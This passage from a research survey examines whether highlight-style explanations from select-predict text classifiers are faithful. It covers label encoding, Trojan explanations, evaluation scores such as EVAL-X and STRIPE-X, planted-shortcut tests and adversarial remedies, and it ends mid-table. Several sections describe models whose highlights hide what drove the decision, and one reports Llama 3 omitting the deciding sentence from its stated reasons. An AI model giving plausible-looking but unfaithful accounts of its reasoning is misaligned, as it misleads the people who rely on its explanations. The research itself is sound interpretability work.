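The usual training objective doesn't discourage this. Under Lei and colleagues' penalties with equal weights, marking the sixth word adds a penalty of 3 (one word and two breaks), while marking "acting is superb" adds 4 (three words and one break). Marking "superb" alone adds only 2, but many reviews have no single word that settles the label, and for those the code gives the right label with a smaller penalty. Training won't necessarily produce the code, since a selector can also lower its loss by marking informative words.

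### Trojan explanations and the mask-only probe

In their 2021 paper, Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for a highlight that carries information in a way its readers would not expect. They describe three forms:

- The mask itself can signal the label, for instance if the selector marks the beginning of the text for one class and the end for the other.
- The marked tokens can stand for labels by an arbitrary convention, such as commas for one class and periods for another. The code made of "the" and "is" is of this kind.
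- One class can win by default. If the selector marks praise in positive reviews and nothing informative in negative ones, the predictor can answer "negative" whenever it sees no praise.

To test whether real masks carry such a signal, they trained a recurrent network to predict a select-predict model's decision from the mask alone, without the words. The table gives the recurrent network's accuracy in percent. A dash means that training didn't converge.

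| | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.11 | – | 54.23 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.22 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.75 | – | 58.38 |
| AGNews (four topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.35 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.33 | 33.45 | – | 38.88 |
| 20News (twenty topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.45 | 11.11 |

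The masks usually reveal something about the decision, and on IMDB the masks from Lei and colleagues' model reveal much more than those from FRESH. This difference is consistent with FRESH training its extractor and classifier separately, which prevents them from jointly learning to encode the decision in the choice of words. The classifier can still learn any signal that the extractor's choices happen to carry.

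Jacovi and Goldberg note that the result shows only that the predictor is not guaranteed to ignore the signal. It does not prove that the predictor uses it. A mask can also correlate with the label even if the selector is not using it to pass the label on. The mask has one digit per word, so it reveals the length of the text, and disappointed reviewers may write more. If reviewers tend to put praise first and complaints last, a selector that marks only relevant phrases will still mark different places in positive and negative reviews. And if a model predicts one class more often than the other, a probe can beat chance by always guessing that class.

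The probe can also miss a code. "The" and "is" occur throughout a typical review, so the position of a single mark is little help in telling which of the two words was selected. A selector could therefore transmit the label perfectly through its choice of word while the probe did little better than chance.

In a second experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg looked for arbitrary conventions. They trained a small network to predict the model's decision from the length of the highlighted text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. This time their baseline was the same counts from the full text, which is better than chance because it includes innocent associations. On IMDB, accuracy was 51.22% with counts from the full text, 57.83% with counts from the highlights of Lei and colleagues' model, and 52.46% with those of FRESH. These differences are smaller, but the counts cover only a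 few of the conventions a model could use, and they would also miss conventions that use "the" and "is".

### A plausible word selected for another reason

A reader would probably find a highlight of only "the" odd. Jacovi and Goldberg's second failure case, the dominant selector, is harder to notice because the highlighted word looks like a sensible reason. In their invented example, the model wrongly classifies the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." as negative and highlights "disappointed".

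In this example, "Iran" is strongly associated with negative labels in the training data. "Disappointed" is a weaker sign, because people also write "not disappointed". The selector has learned to imitate human highlights, and people avoid marking "Iran" as a reason to dislike a film. So the selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed". If the film were about Hawaii, the prediction would be positive.

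This works because the predictor receives a word only when the selector has chosen it. In an invented example, 1,000 training reviews contain "disappointed" and 600 of them are negative. The selector, which has access to the full text of each review, chooses the word in only 500 of them, of which 475 are negative. The predictor then learns to treat "disappointed" as 95% likely to mean a negative review, although the word alone makes it only 60% likely. The extra confidence comes from words that the highlight doesn't show.

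Jacovi and Goldberg write that a model rewarded for both accurate predictions and human-looking highlights has an incentive to lie. The wording is odd, since their paper warns against reading intentions into models and the training loss can produce this behavior without any intention. Human supervision of the selector raised agreement with annotators on MultiRC, but it can also replace a revealing highlight with an acceptable one without changing what drives the decision.

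Another of their examples is a long, mixed review of a book holder, which two imaginary models both classify as positive. The first model highlights only the word "nice", while the second highlights several passages, both favorable and unfavorable. The first highlight doesn't show whether the product's sturdiness affected the classification, because the selector may have used the whole review to decide and then passed along a word that trivially supports the result. The second highlight looks more like a summary from which the predictor had to determine the classification itself. Preferring the second seems reasonable, but a longer highlight gives the selector more room to encode the answer in its choice of words, so its appearance doesn't prove how much of the decision each component made.

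### Loss of accuracy

The third problem is that select-predict models often make more mistakes than models that read everything. On the movie reviews, Jacovi and Goldberg calculate that the error grows by 160% for Lei and colleagues' design and by 20% for FRESH. The full-text model scored 0.95, so these are increases on a small error. Jacovi and Goldberg collected the figures from several papers with different architectures and don't treat them as a ranking of the methods.

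Their objection is that people can explain a decision without making it worse. This is true, but a person who marks a review has usually read all of it before deciding on a label, and a predictor has not. The comparison is therefore mainly an argument about whether the label should be decided before or after the words are selected. A small loss of accuracy is also not reassuring by itself, since the model that uses "the" and "is" is as accurate as its own selector.

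### Why the best solution can be a single feature

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that for a broad class of jointly trained models, a code of this kind is the best possible solution. The selector in these models switches each of D input features on or off, and the predictor receives the selected features with a mask symbol in place of each of the others. Training maximizes

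E[log q<sub>pred</sub>(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)]

Here, s is the mask the selector draws for input x, m(x, s) is the masked input, y is the label, and R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features.

If the input determines the label and there are at most as many classes as features, the optimal selector marks at most one feature per input. The proof constructs a code in which the selector identifies the class and marks the feature whose position stands for it, and the predictor recovers the class from that position. The predictions are perfect, so marking more features can't improve the first term and only adds to the penalty. For nine words and two classes, the mask 100000000 could stand for "positive" and the empty mask for "negative".

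If the input leaves the label uncertain, masks can encode probabilities instead of labels. For a nine-word input, one of the 512 possible masks could stand for a 0.92 probability of "positive" and another for 0.85. The predictor could then get the probability from the mask without using any of the words.

The proof describes the optimum, and training may end far from it. The proof also assumes that the predictor receives the positions of the selected words. If the model deletes the unselected words, the identity of the remaining ones can still carry a code, as in the example with "the" and "is".

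However, training can come very close to the optimum. Jethani and colleagues had an existing method, L2X, select just one of the 784 pixels in each image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw whole images. One pixel can't contain that much information about the digit, so the selector must have encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

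To detect this, they propose an evaluation called EVAL-X, which scores the highlights with a separate model that has never seen the selector's choices. It trains on random masks r, which keep each feature with probability 0.5, by maximizing

E[log q<sub>eval</sub>(y | m(x, r))]

With enough data and a flexible enough model, an evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs learns the true probability of each label given any subset of the features. Random masks leave "the" visible in positive and negative reviews alike, so the evaluator would learn that the word barely helps predict the label, and a highlight of "the" would score close to chance. Training a new model on the highlights themselves would not work, because that model would learn the code linking highlights to labels, just as the original predictor did.

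Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X's one-pixel highlights fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The accuracy of two other jointly trained methods fell from about 93% to 50.3% and 56.9%. Jethani and colleagues also built a selector, REAL-X, that learns from a predictor trained only on random masks. Because that predictor never adapts to the selector, the two can't learn a shared code. REAL-X's accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

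The experiments used images and artificial data, and the random masks would need changing for long texts. Keeping each of a movie review's 774 tokens with probability 0.5 leaves 387 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. A highlight covering 30% of the review has 232 tokens, eleven standard deviations below the average, so the evaluator would practically never be trained on a text that short. Varying the share of masked tokens between 0 and 100%, as Madsen and colleagues do in their masked fine-tuning, would avoid this.

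### The word that determines which words count

The same objective can also leave out features that determine which other features matter, which Jethani and colleagues call control flow features. In their example, a patient has chest pain, and a blood test for troponin indicates whether the heart is injured. If it is, doctors should use cardiac imaging to judge the risk of death. Otherwise, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the relevant image and pass on only that image. The predictor can infer how to interpret the image from its type, so including the troponin value would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

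The word "but" has a similar role in the running example review. A selector could use it to choose "superb" over "thin" and then leave it out of the highlight. Highlighting "superb" is harder to criticize than highlighting "the", since "superb" is evidence for the label, but it still hides why the selector chose that word over "thin".

In three artificial datasets where one feature determines which others matter, the jointly trained methods selected that feature for only 24 to 62% of the inputs. REAL-X selected it for every input, but it also selected more irrelevant features than two of the three other methods.

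### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cover all these cases with one definition. Let v be a particular mask, x<sub>v</sub> the words at its marked positions, and E<sub>v</sub> an indicator that is 1 if the selector chose v for this text and 0 otherwise. Highlights encode if the selector produces, with probability above zero, highlights with mask v and words a for which

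P(y | x<sub>v</sub> = a, E<sub>v</sub> = 1) ≠ P(y | x<sub>v</sub> = a)

The right-hand side is the probability of the label given only that these words occur in these positions. The left-hand side also conditions on the selector having chosen them. If the two differ, the choice contains information about the label that the words don't. In the example with "disappointed", ignoring positions, the probabilities of a negative label are 0.95 and 0.60.

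Encoding occurs if and only if two conditions hold. First, the highlighted words don't determine whether the selector would choose them. Second, the choice gives information about the label beyond what the words themselves give. A selector that tosses a coin to choose between the first and last word meets only the first condition, so its highlights don't encode, even if they are useless.

The definition is strict enough that even a sensible highlight encodes a little. For example, a good selector would leave "superb" unmarked in "The trailer was superb but the film is not". Because the selector avoids such cases, "superb" goes with positive labels more often when it is marked than it does in general. For most real selectors, it is probably more useful to ask how much they encode than whether they encode at all.

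The label in the definition can be the true one or the model's prediction. Puli and colleagues separate the two because explaining data and explaining a model are different aims. In a select-predict model without randomness, the highlighted words and their positions determine the prediction. When the definition uses the model's prediction, a highlight therefore avoids encoding only if the model makes the same prediction for every text with those words in those positions. A guarantee about the predictor's input is much weaker than this condition.

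### Scoring highlights by how much they encode

Puli and colleagues call an evaluation a weak detector of encoding if the highlights with the best possible score never encode, and a strong detector if every method that doesn't encode scores above every method that does. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one.

In one example, the inputs a, b and c are independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. A method marks a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never marks c. When a is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7 overall, but with probability 0.9 if the method marked a. The method therefore encodes, because its choice of input gives information about the label beyond the value of that input.

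Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · E[I(E<sub>v</sub>; y | x<sub>v</sub> = a)]

I is the mutual information, which measures how much the selector's choice reveals about the label once the marked values are known. It is zero on average exactly when the method doesn't encode. In the example, the formulas give these scores, with α set to 20 as in the paper's experiments. Higher is better, and a coin-toss guess scores −0.69.

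| What the method marks | Encodes | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever of a and b counts | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Whichever of a and b counts, and c | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to the method that reveals everything relevant. But if a highlight can contain only one input, EVAL-X gives a higher score to the method that hides the controlling feature, c. REAL-X has the same limitation because it trains its selector on nearly the same score. When Puli and colleagues restricted REAL-X to one input, it hid the controlling feature in at least 80% of cases in a simulation. In a task with pictures of cats and dogs, where a color determined which of two pictures gave the label, REAL-X hid the color in every case.

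STRIPE-X ranks the hidden-c method last, as a strong detector should. This ranking may not always be desirable, because a method that marks c alone scores higher even though c alone gives a reader no evidence about the label, while marking a or b gives some. The penalty is better for warning that something is missing than for choosing the most helpful highlight. In the proof, α is also chosen after the encoding method is known, so a fixed value such as 20 can fail to catch slight encoding.

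Puli and colleagues also show that tests on the unselected words can fail completely. Once a method has selected the input that matters, the two remaining inputs carry no information about the label, so a retraining test like ROAR gives the hidden-c method a perfect score. Deleting the selected words does expose the cruder code, because removing "the" from the example review leaves "superb" in place.

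They also tried STRIPE-X on text, using artificial reviews that describe a day and a movie with one adjective each. A second sentence either ends the review or tells the reader to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama 3, a language model, for the sentiment and all the words it used to choose that sentiment. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the sentence that determined which one applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the −0.69 that any method without encoding reaches.

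### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg change the order of the steps. They argue that a selector trained on the task can determine the answer before it selects anything, so a select-predict highlight may not be a summary made before the decision, even though it looks like one. A selector without any information about the task could produce a real summary, but they knew of no model that worked this way.

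Their alternative, predict-select-verify, provides evidence for a decision already made. The predictor p first reads the full text and makes the prediction ŷ = p(x). A selector then looks for a highlight h that satisfies

p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ

The same predictor has to handle full texts and fragments, so the method uses a BERT-style model and includes randomly highlighted texts in its fine-tuning. This is close to the mask searches used with ordinary classifiers, but the result comes with a definite claim.

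The procedure guarantees that the selector chose the marked words after the prediction, that the words support that prediction, and that the predictor can repeat it from those words alone. The selector therefore can't have influenced the prediction, which rules out a dominant selector and any code by which the selector transmits the answer. The procedure also can't lower accuracy, because the final answer is the one from the full text.

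The highlight may still omit words that the model used, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim otherwise. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" if a review contains "but" or "superb", and "negative" otherwise. It answers "positive" for the running review, and "superb" alone passes the verification. This highlight hides the shortcut of answering "positive" whenever "but" appears. A reader might expect the answer to change if "dreadful" replaced "superb", but it would stay positive because the review would still contain "but". Many other highlights also pass, including the full text.

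Verification can even accept words with no influence, because it checks only whether the predicted class is the same, not how confident the model is. If the predictor gives an empty text a probability of 0.55 for "positive", the empty highlight passes for a positive review, and "the" probably does too. The selector therefore needs another rule for choosing useful evidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest choosing evidence that explains why the model predicted one class rather than another. The user marks words that seem to support the other class, and the program checks whether the predictor assigns them that class. If it does, the program searches for the smallest addition that restores the original prediction. In the running review, a user who expected "negative" might mark "plot is thin". If the predictor classifies that fragment as negative and "plot is thin superb" as positive, adding "superb"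 was enough to outweigh the complaint.

They show this on a news item about a software flaw in Siemens phones, which a model classified as science and technology instead of business. Given only the body of the article, without its title, the model chose business. Adding any one of the title words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" changed the answer to science and technology. A developer can act on that information. But the paper gives only a few examples, chosen from the model's errors, and does not measure how often the procedure finds the words that mattered in the full text.

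### What a guarantee about the predictor is worth

Supporters of select-predict models can accept most of this criticism and still defend the narrower claim that, given the selected words, nothing else in the text affected the predictor. This is true of every input. The claim doesn't hold for predict-select-verify, because it predicts from the full text.

Part of the disagreement is about what "the decision" refers to. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that select-predict models can't guarantee that the marked words are sufficient for the decision, or that they include all the information behind it. If the decision is only the predictor's final step, the marked words meet both conditions by design, apart from information carried by the choice of words itself. If it is the whole process from review to label, they fail the second condition whenever an unselected word influenced the selector. A user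 who disputes a decision usually cares about the whole process, so it would matter to them that the unselected word "Iran" changed the outcome, even though the predictor never saw it.

The narrower guarantee lets a developer separate errors in which the selector passed on the wrong words from errors in which the predictor misinterpreted the right ones. It also lets the developer check directly for codes, because short fragments are the predictor's normal input. The developer can give the predictor "the" by itself, or "disappointed" in a highlight that a person selected, and compare its confidence with how often reviews containing those words are positive or negative.

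## Controlled experiments with planted cues, random selections and attacks

In natural text, nobody knows which words a model used, so there is no right answer to compare a highlight with. Scoring methods can also contradict one another. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four of them on one BERT prediction for a sentence from a film review. Gradient length gave the name "eastwood" the highest score, LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on people's names could not use these scores to check.

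Researchers can avoid the problem by planting a word in the data that determines the label. After checking that the model has learned to use this word, they see whether the highlight contains it.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues used three datasets: IMDB film reviews, short sentences from SST-2, and Wikipedia comments labeled as toxic or not. They enlarged each dataset by 20% by copying some of its texts and inserting special tokens that set the copies' labels. If "#0" stands for "negative", the running review might become "The plot is thin but #0 the acting is superb", with the label "negative".

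The experiments used three kinds of planted shortcut. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In another, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the ordered pair, both "#0" and "#1" appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. The two-token versions imitate a real shortcut, in which classifiers trained on IMDB learn to look for ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" means little by itself.

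Models trained on the mixed data correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts with planted tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50% on them. The planted tokens were needed to classify these texts and the models trained on the mixed data used them, so a correct highlight should pick them out. The table gives the results on IMDB. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, counting the top two tokens for two-token shortcuts and only the top one otherwise. The LSTM is an older recurrent network.

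| | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
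| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

For BERT, the length of the gradient vector works best, although some researchers consider it unsuitable because it has no sign. Averaging the vector's components, so that positive and negative values cancel, finds the shortcut less than half the time. For the LSTM, the vector length scores about 0.5 on both two-token shortcuts, the same score a method would get if it always found one token and missed the other.

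In ERASER's deletion tests, LIME did much better than gradient scores. Here, for BERT, the gradient's length beats LIME on all six combinations of dataset and two-token shortcut. This fits the suspicion that deletion tests favor methods that themselves work by deleting words, though ERASER's classifiers were built differently and may have suited gradients less. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

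A model that already classifies well could ignore a planted cue. To prevent this, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) first reassigns labels so that the original text predicts them less well, then adds the cue. The study tested select-predict models as well as attribution methods. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in this study, training difficulties led select-predict models to choose words that, by construction, had no influence on the label.

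### Weaker cues: actors' names

Shortcuts in natural data are rarely as strong as a token that always gives the label. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in two-sentence excerpts from IMDB reviews and trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the excerpts as positive or negative. One "Good" actor appeared only in positive excerpts and one "Bad" actor only in negative ones. The names were in 0.3% of the 24,862 training excerpts, or roughly 75.

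GPT-2 classified 84.1% of positive test excerpts correctly with the original names, but only 54.3% after the researchers substituted the Bad actor. Substituting the Good actor in negative excerpts lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%. When 1% of the training data contained a shortcut, GPT-2 misclassified every excerpt with the misleading actor. Even a name that appeared in 0.1% of the data, with a fifth of its appearances in the "wrong" class, lowered accuracy by 4 points.

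To trace the effect inside GPT-2, the researchers then ran excerpts with a neutral name and copied in selected internal values from a run with the Bad actor. A few attention heads in the late layers attend strongly to the name and push the output toward a label. The information they use is added to the name mainly in the first layer. Accuracy on positive excerpts was 83.1% with a neutral name and 63.5% with the Bad actor. Copying only the values on this route lowered accuracy to 72.1%, so the route accounts for a little over half the effect.

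Eshuijs and colleagues turned this into a scoring method, Head-based Token Attribution, which traces what these heads contribute back to the input tokens. They report that it detects shortcuts well and that switching off the heads it identifies greatly reduces the shortcut's effect while changing little else in the classification.

### From planted cues to natural ones

Failing a planted-cue test is more informative than passing it. If a method misses a planted token that fully determines the label, there is little reason to trust it with subtler cues. A method that finds the token has passed an easy test, because the token is new to the model, never ambiguous, and strong enough to override the rest of the text. A natural cue such as "superb" is harder to find, because it is one of many favorable words and its effect depends on the words around it.

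Planted tokens also differ from ordinary words in what the model has learned about them beforehand. "Superb" appears many times in BERT's pretraining text, while "#0" has no meaning until the experiment gives it one. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that attribution scores for part of a language model's input change with whether the model has already stored the same information in its weights. A passage can support the answer and still get a low score because the model could produce the answer without it. A method that reliably finds planted tokens could therefore still underrate familiar words.

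A highlight can get a perfect score without showing how the cue works. In the ordered-pair shortcut, the order of two tokens determines the label, but a highlight that marks both tokens doesn't show that their order matters. Planted tokens also test only cues that a highlight can mark. If a model relies on the overlap between two sentences, there is no particular word that the highlight should mark.

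Results from one model may not hold for another, as with the LSTM and BERT. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave language models several examples of a task, only one of which settled which rule to follow, and checked whether attribution methods identified that example. A simple method worked best, and gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models. Planted cues therefore have a fairly narrow practical use. A developer who suspects a certain kind of shortcut can plant a similar one in the same data, train the same kind of model, and choose the method that finds it.

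### Degeneration and a third model

Training a select-predict model can itself create a cue. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call it degeneration when the selector encodes the label in trivial features, such as punctuation or position.

Yu and colleagues looked for degeneration in Lei and colleagues' model, using beer reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance. The model tended to select color words. It selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no" from a review that calls a beer "pretty gross" and compares it to swamp water. Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector had assigned some color words to positive reviews and others to negative ones. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the whole input. These results suggest degeneration but don't prove it, because reviewers may really prefer some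 colors of beer to others.

Their remedy adds a third model, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. If the selector marks only "the" in the running review, "superb" is left over and the complement predictor will do well. The selector therefore minimizes

L<sub>p</sub> + λ · max(0, L<sub>p</sub> − L<sub>c</sub> + h)

plus penalties for length and breaks. L<sub>p</sub> is the predictor's loss, L<sub>c</sub> is the complement predictor's, and h is the margin by which the complement predictor should do worse. A code made of trivial words can make L<sub>p</sub> small, but it leaves L<sub>c</sub> small too, so the second term stays large.

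Yu and colleagues also tried a label-aware selector, which receives a full-text classifier's prediction as input. This should make good evidence easier to find, but it also lets the selector encode that prediction in its selection. The table shows results for predicting appearance ratings on complete beer reviews. Precision and recall measure agreement with annotators. A full-text model was 87.6% accurate.

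| | Accuracy, 10% selected | Precision, 10% selected | Accuracy, 20% selected | Recall, 20% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.7 | 17.8 | 72.3 | 19.8 |
| Lei and colleagues | 82.1 | 86.1 | 83.9 | 80.0 |
| With complement predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Label-aware selector | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.5 | 59.6 |
| Label-aware, with complement predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 79.4 |

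The label-aware selector nearly matches the full-text model's accuracy while choosing worse words, as expected if its choices reveal the label. Adding the complement predictor raises precision by 17 points and lowers accuracy by less than one point.

Highlights still leave out some of the evidence. On the reviews cut down to appearance, a model that read only the unselected words was 85.8% accurate when the label-aware selector was trained alone and 73.6% accurate when it was trained with the complement predictor. Guessing would give about 50%. When two human evaluators read reviews with the highlights hidden, they guessed the sentiment correctly 63.5% of the time for Lei and colleagues' model and 58.0% of the time for the label-aware model with the complement predictor.

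Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector can still get past the complement predictor by marking all the good evidence plus one or two words that encode its answer. The main predictor can then use only those words, while the complement predictor finds nothing useful in the unmarked text. The highlight looks even more reasonable than before.

### Synonyms that change the highlight

Zheng and colleagues argue that the selector still needs explaining, since the predictor's input is visible. To test whether the selector's choices are at least predictable, they trained the select-predict models of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings, Aziz and Titov on film-review sentences with five sentiment classes. The models selected about a quarter of the words and were 43.3% and 47.3% accurate.

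The researchers then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a synonym, such as "piece" with "slice". They used BERT to generate 30 words that would sound natural in the sentence, and a dictionary of synonyms to exclude those that would change its meaning. People checked 100 of the new sentences and found that 91 had kept their sentiment, and that the original highlight was still adequate for all 91.

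Zheng and colleagues counted only replacements that left the model's prediction unchanged. The highlight still changed in 22.6% of cases for Lei and colleagues' model and in 33.5% for the model of Bastings, Aziz and Titov. In the second model, only 29.6% of the highlight changes were at the replaced word, and the others were often five or more words away. The changes were spread over most sentences.

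Graduate students who knew machine learning did little better than chance at predicting these changes. After seeing ten examples of the model's choices, they matched highlights to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, compared with an average of 40 from guessing.

These results show that the selectors are hard to understand, but not that they encode anything. Most of the changes involved a single word. In the model of Bastings, Aziz and Titov, a word counted as selected if its mask value was above zero, so a drop from 0.01 to 0 would count as a change despite hardly affecting the predictor. But someone who reads a highlight as the reason for a decision would probably expect it to stay the same when a word elsewhere in the sentence is replaced with a synonym.

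### A period as the reason for a positive review

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, give an example of degeneration. A beer review describes the appearance as "murky, semi-opaque honey" with a "low head" and has a positive label for appearance. A model of Lei and colleagues' design predicts "positive" but selects only a period from the text as its highlight. Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example, so it shows that such highlights occur but doesn't show how often.

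Periods occur in positive and negative reviews alike. Liu and colleagues call a pattern T trivial if it is independent of the label Y, so that P(Y | T) = P(Y). They argue that this independence can disappear once a selector g controls when the predictor sees the pattern. The predictor then learns P(Y | T, g) from the reviews in which g selected T, rather than P(Y | T) from all reviews.

Suppose 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews all contain periods, and an untrained selector happens to mark a period in 110 of the positive ones and 90 of the negative ones. Of the 200 reviews where the predictor receives a period, 55% are positive, so it learns to assign "positive" a slightly higher probability when given one. The selector can then lower the loss by marking periods more often in positive reviews and less often in negative ones. This increases the imbalance, and the predictor becomes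 more confident.

The result is label encoding as Puli and colleagues define it. Liu and colleagues explain how it can begin in a dataset with no shortcut. Their argument is sound as probability theory, but it shows only that the process is possible. Selecting informative words also lowers the loss, usually by more early in training, and the model may learn to select them first.

### Random fragments: selection or memorization?

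Liu and colleagues trained a selector on beer reviews labeled for aroma, using only the penalties for length and breaks. Without accuracy in its objective, it chose about 10% of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. The full-text predictor was right only about 58% of the time on the same fragments. The researchers conclude that the fragments contain very little sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned to treat trivial patterns as evidence.

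Overfitting seems a better explanation than a correlation created by the selector. This selector got no feedback from the labels, so nothing trained it to choose differently in positive and negative reviews. If it had created a correlation anyway, the correlation should carry over to new reviews, because the same selector chooses the words there. But the predictor did not generalize well to the validation data, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A tenth of an average review is about 14 words, and few such fragments would be identical among some 30,000 training reviews, so a neural network can memorize their labels.

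The 58% probably also understates how much sentiment the fragments contain, because the full-text predictor had not been trained on fragments. Yu and colleagues trained predictors on randomly selected words and got 65.7% accuracy with a tenth of the text and 72.3% with a fifth. The comparison is rough because they predicted appearance ratings rather than aroma ratings.

Training a predictor on the same fragments with shuffled labels would help settle the question. If it also reached 95%, memorization alone could explain the result. Even without that test, the experiment reveals a weakness of joint training. If a predictor can fit the training labels with almost any words, its loss gives the selector little signal for choosing better ones.

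### An attacker that looks for trivial patterns

Liu and colleagues' remedy also adds a third model. Their attacker selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a period means "positive", the attacker can mark periods in negative reviews. If the predictor relies on real praise, the attacker will have trouble finding any in most negative reviews. For two classes, the attacker f<sub>a</sub> minimizes

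H(1 − Y, f<sub>p</sub>(f<sub>a</sub>(X)))

where H is the cross-entropy loss, X is the review and f<sub>p</sub> is the predictor. The predictor has its usual loss on the selector's highlights and an additional one,

H([0.5, 0.5], f<sub>p</sub>(f<sub>a</sub>(X)))

which trains it to give both classes a probability of 0.5 when it reads the attacker's selection.

Mixed reviews are a difficulty. In the running review, the attacker could mark "plot is thin", and the predictor would then learn to treat a real complaint as neutral. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this can go. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews in which the selector finds a certain favorable phrase, and P₂ the share of negative reviews in which the attacker finds it. The predictor's probability of "positive" for that phrase settles at

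1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

which is at least 0.75 as long as the phrase is no more common in negative reviews than in positive ones. So real evidence keeps much of its weight.

The same formula suggests that the remedy weakens trivial patterns but doesn't eliminate them. If the selector marks a period in every positive review and the attacker marks one in every negative review, P₁ and P₂ are both 1, and the predictor still gives the period a 0.75 probability of "positive". A phrase that occurs in only a fifth as many negative reviews as positive ones gets about 0.92. Training should therefore shift toward the phrase, but the period still counts as evidence for "positive".

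The table gives token F1 before and after adding the attacker to Lei and colleagues' design.

| Share of text selected | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 48.8 → 57.8 | 63.7 → 66.6 | 58.7 → 62.0 |
| About 20% | 72.1 → 76.2 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 58.8 → 59.7 |
| About 30% | 65.7 → 73.3 | 52.0 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 43.7 |

Overlap also rose on three sets of hotel reviews, with the largest gain for service, from 33.5 to 47.1. Adding the attacker to FR, a later method whose selector and predictor share an encoder, also improved all 12 of these results, by 0.2 to 6.9 points. When FR used BERT as its encoder, adding the attacker raised its scores on the three beer tasks by 2.4 to 7.2 points.

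Liu and colleagues used one random seed for all the text experiments, which is a concern because jointly trained models vary so much between random starts. Results improved in every setting, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be luck, but individual differences could be much larger or smaller in another run. Higher overlap with annotators' highlights is reasonable evidence that the selector marks fewer periods, but not that its highlights are more faithful.

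Liu and colleagues also measured how often the attacker succeeds. It changed an ordinary predictor's answer very often, but after the additional training it succeeded only about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. They take the high rate as proof that the predictor had learned trivial patterns, but the attacker may have found real opposing evidence, since a beer review can criticize one thing and praise another. The drop to 50% is also close to what the additional loss directly trains the predictor to produce.

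### Misleading text added to the input

If a selector leaves out misleading text, the predictor can't use it. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this protects select-predict models. The researchers inserted a sentence at the beginning or end of each test input without changing the correct answer. Random words or a sentence from Wikipedia lowered scores by only 1 or 2 points. The stronger attack used sentences made to mislead, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive review of a beer's appearance. For MultiRC, the researchers replaced nouns and adjectives in the question and candidate answer with antonyms, and inserted the result into the passage.

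The table gives accuracy before and after this attack, except for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset scored with F1. It covers a BERT model that uses the full input and two select-predict models, Paranjape and colleagues' information bottleneck model and SPECTRA, which chooses its mask without random sampling.

| | Full text | Information bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
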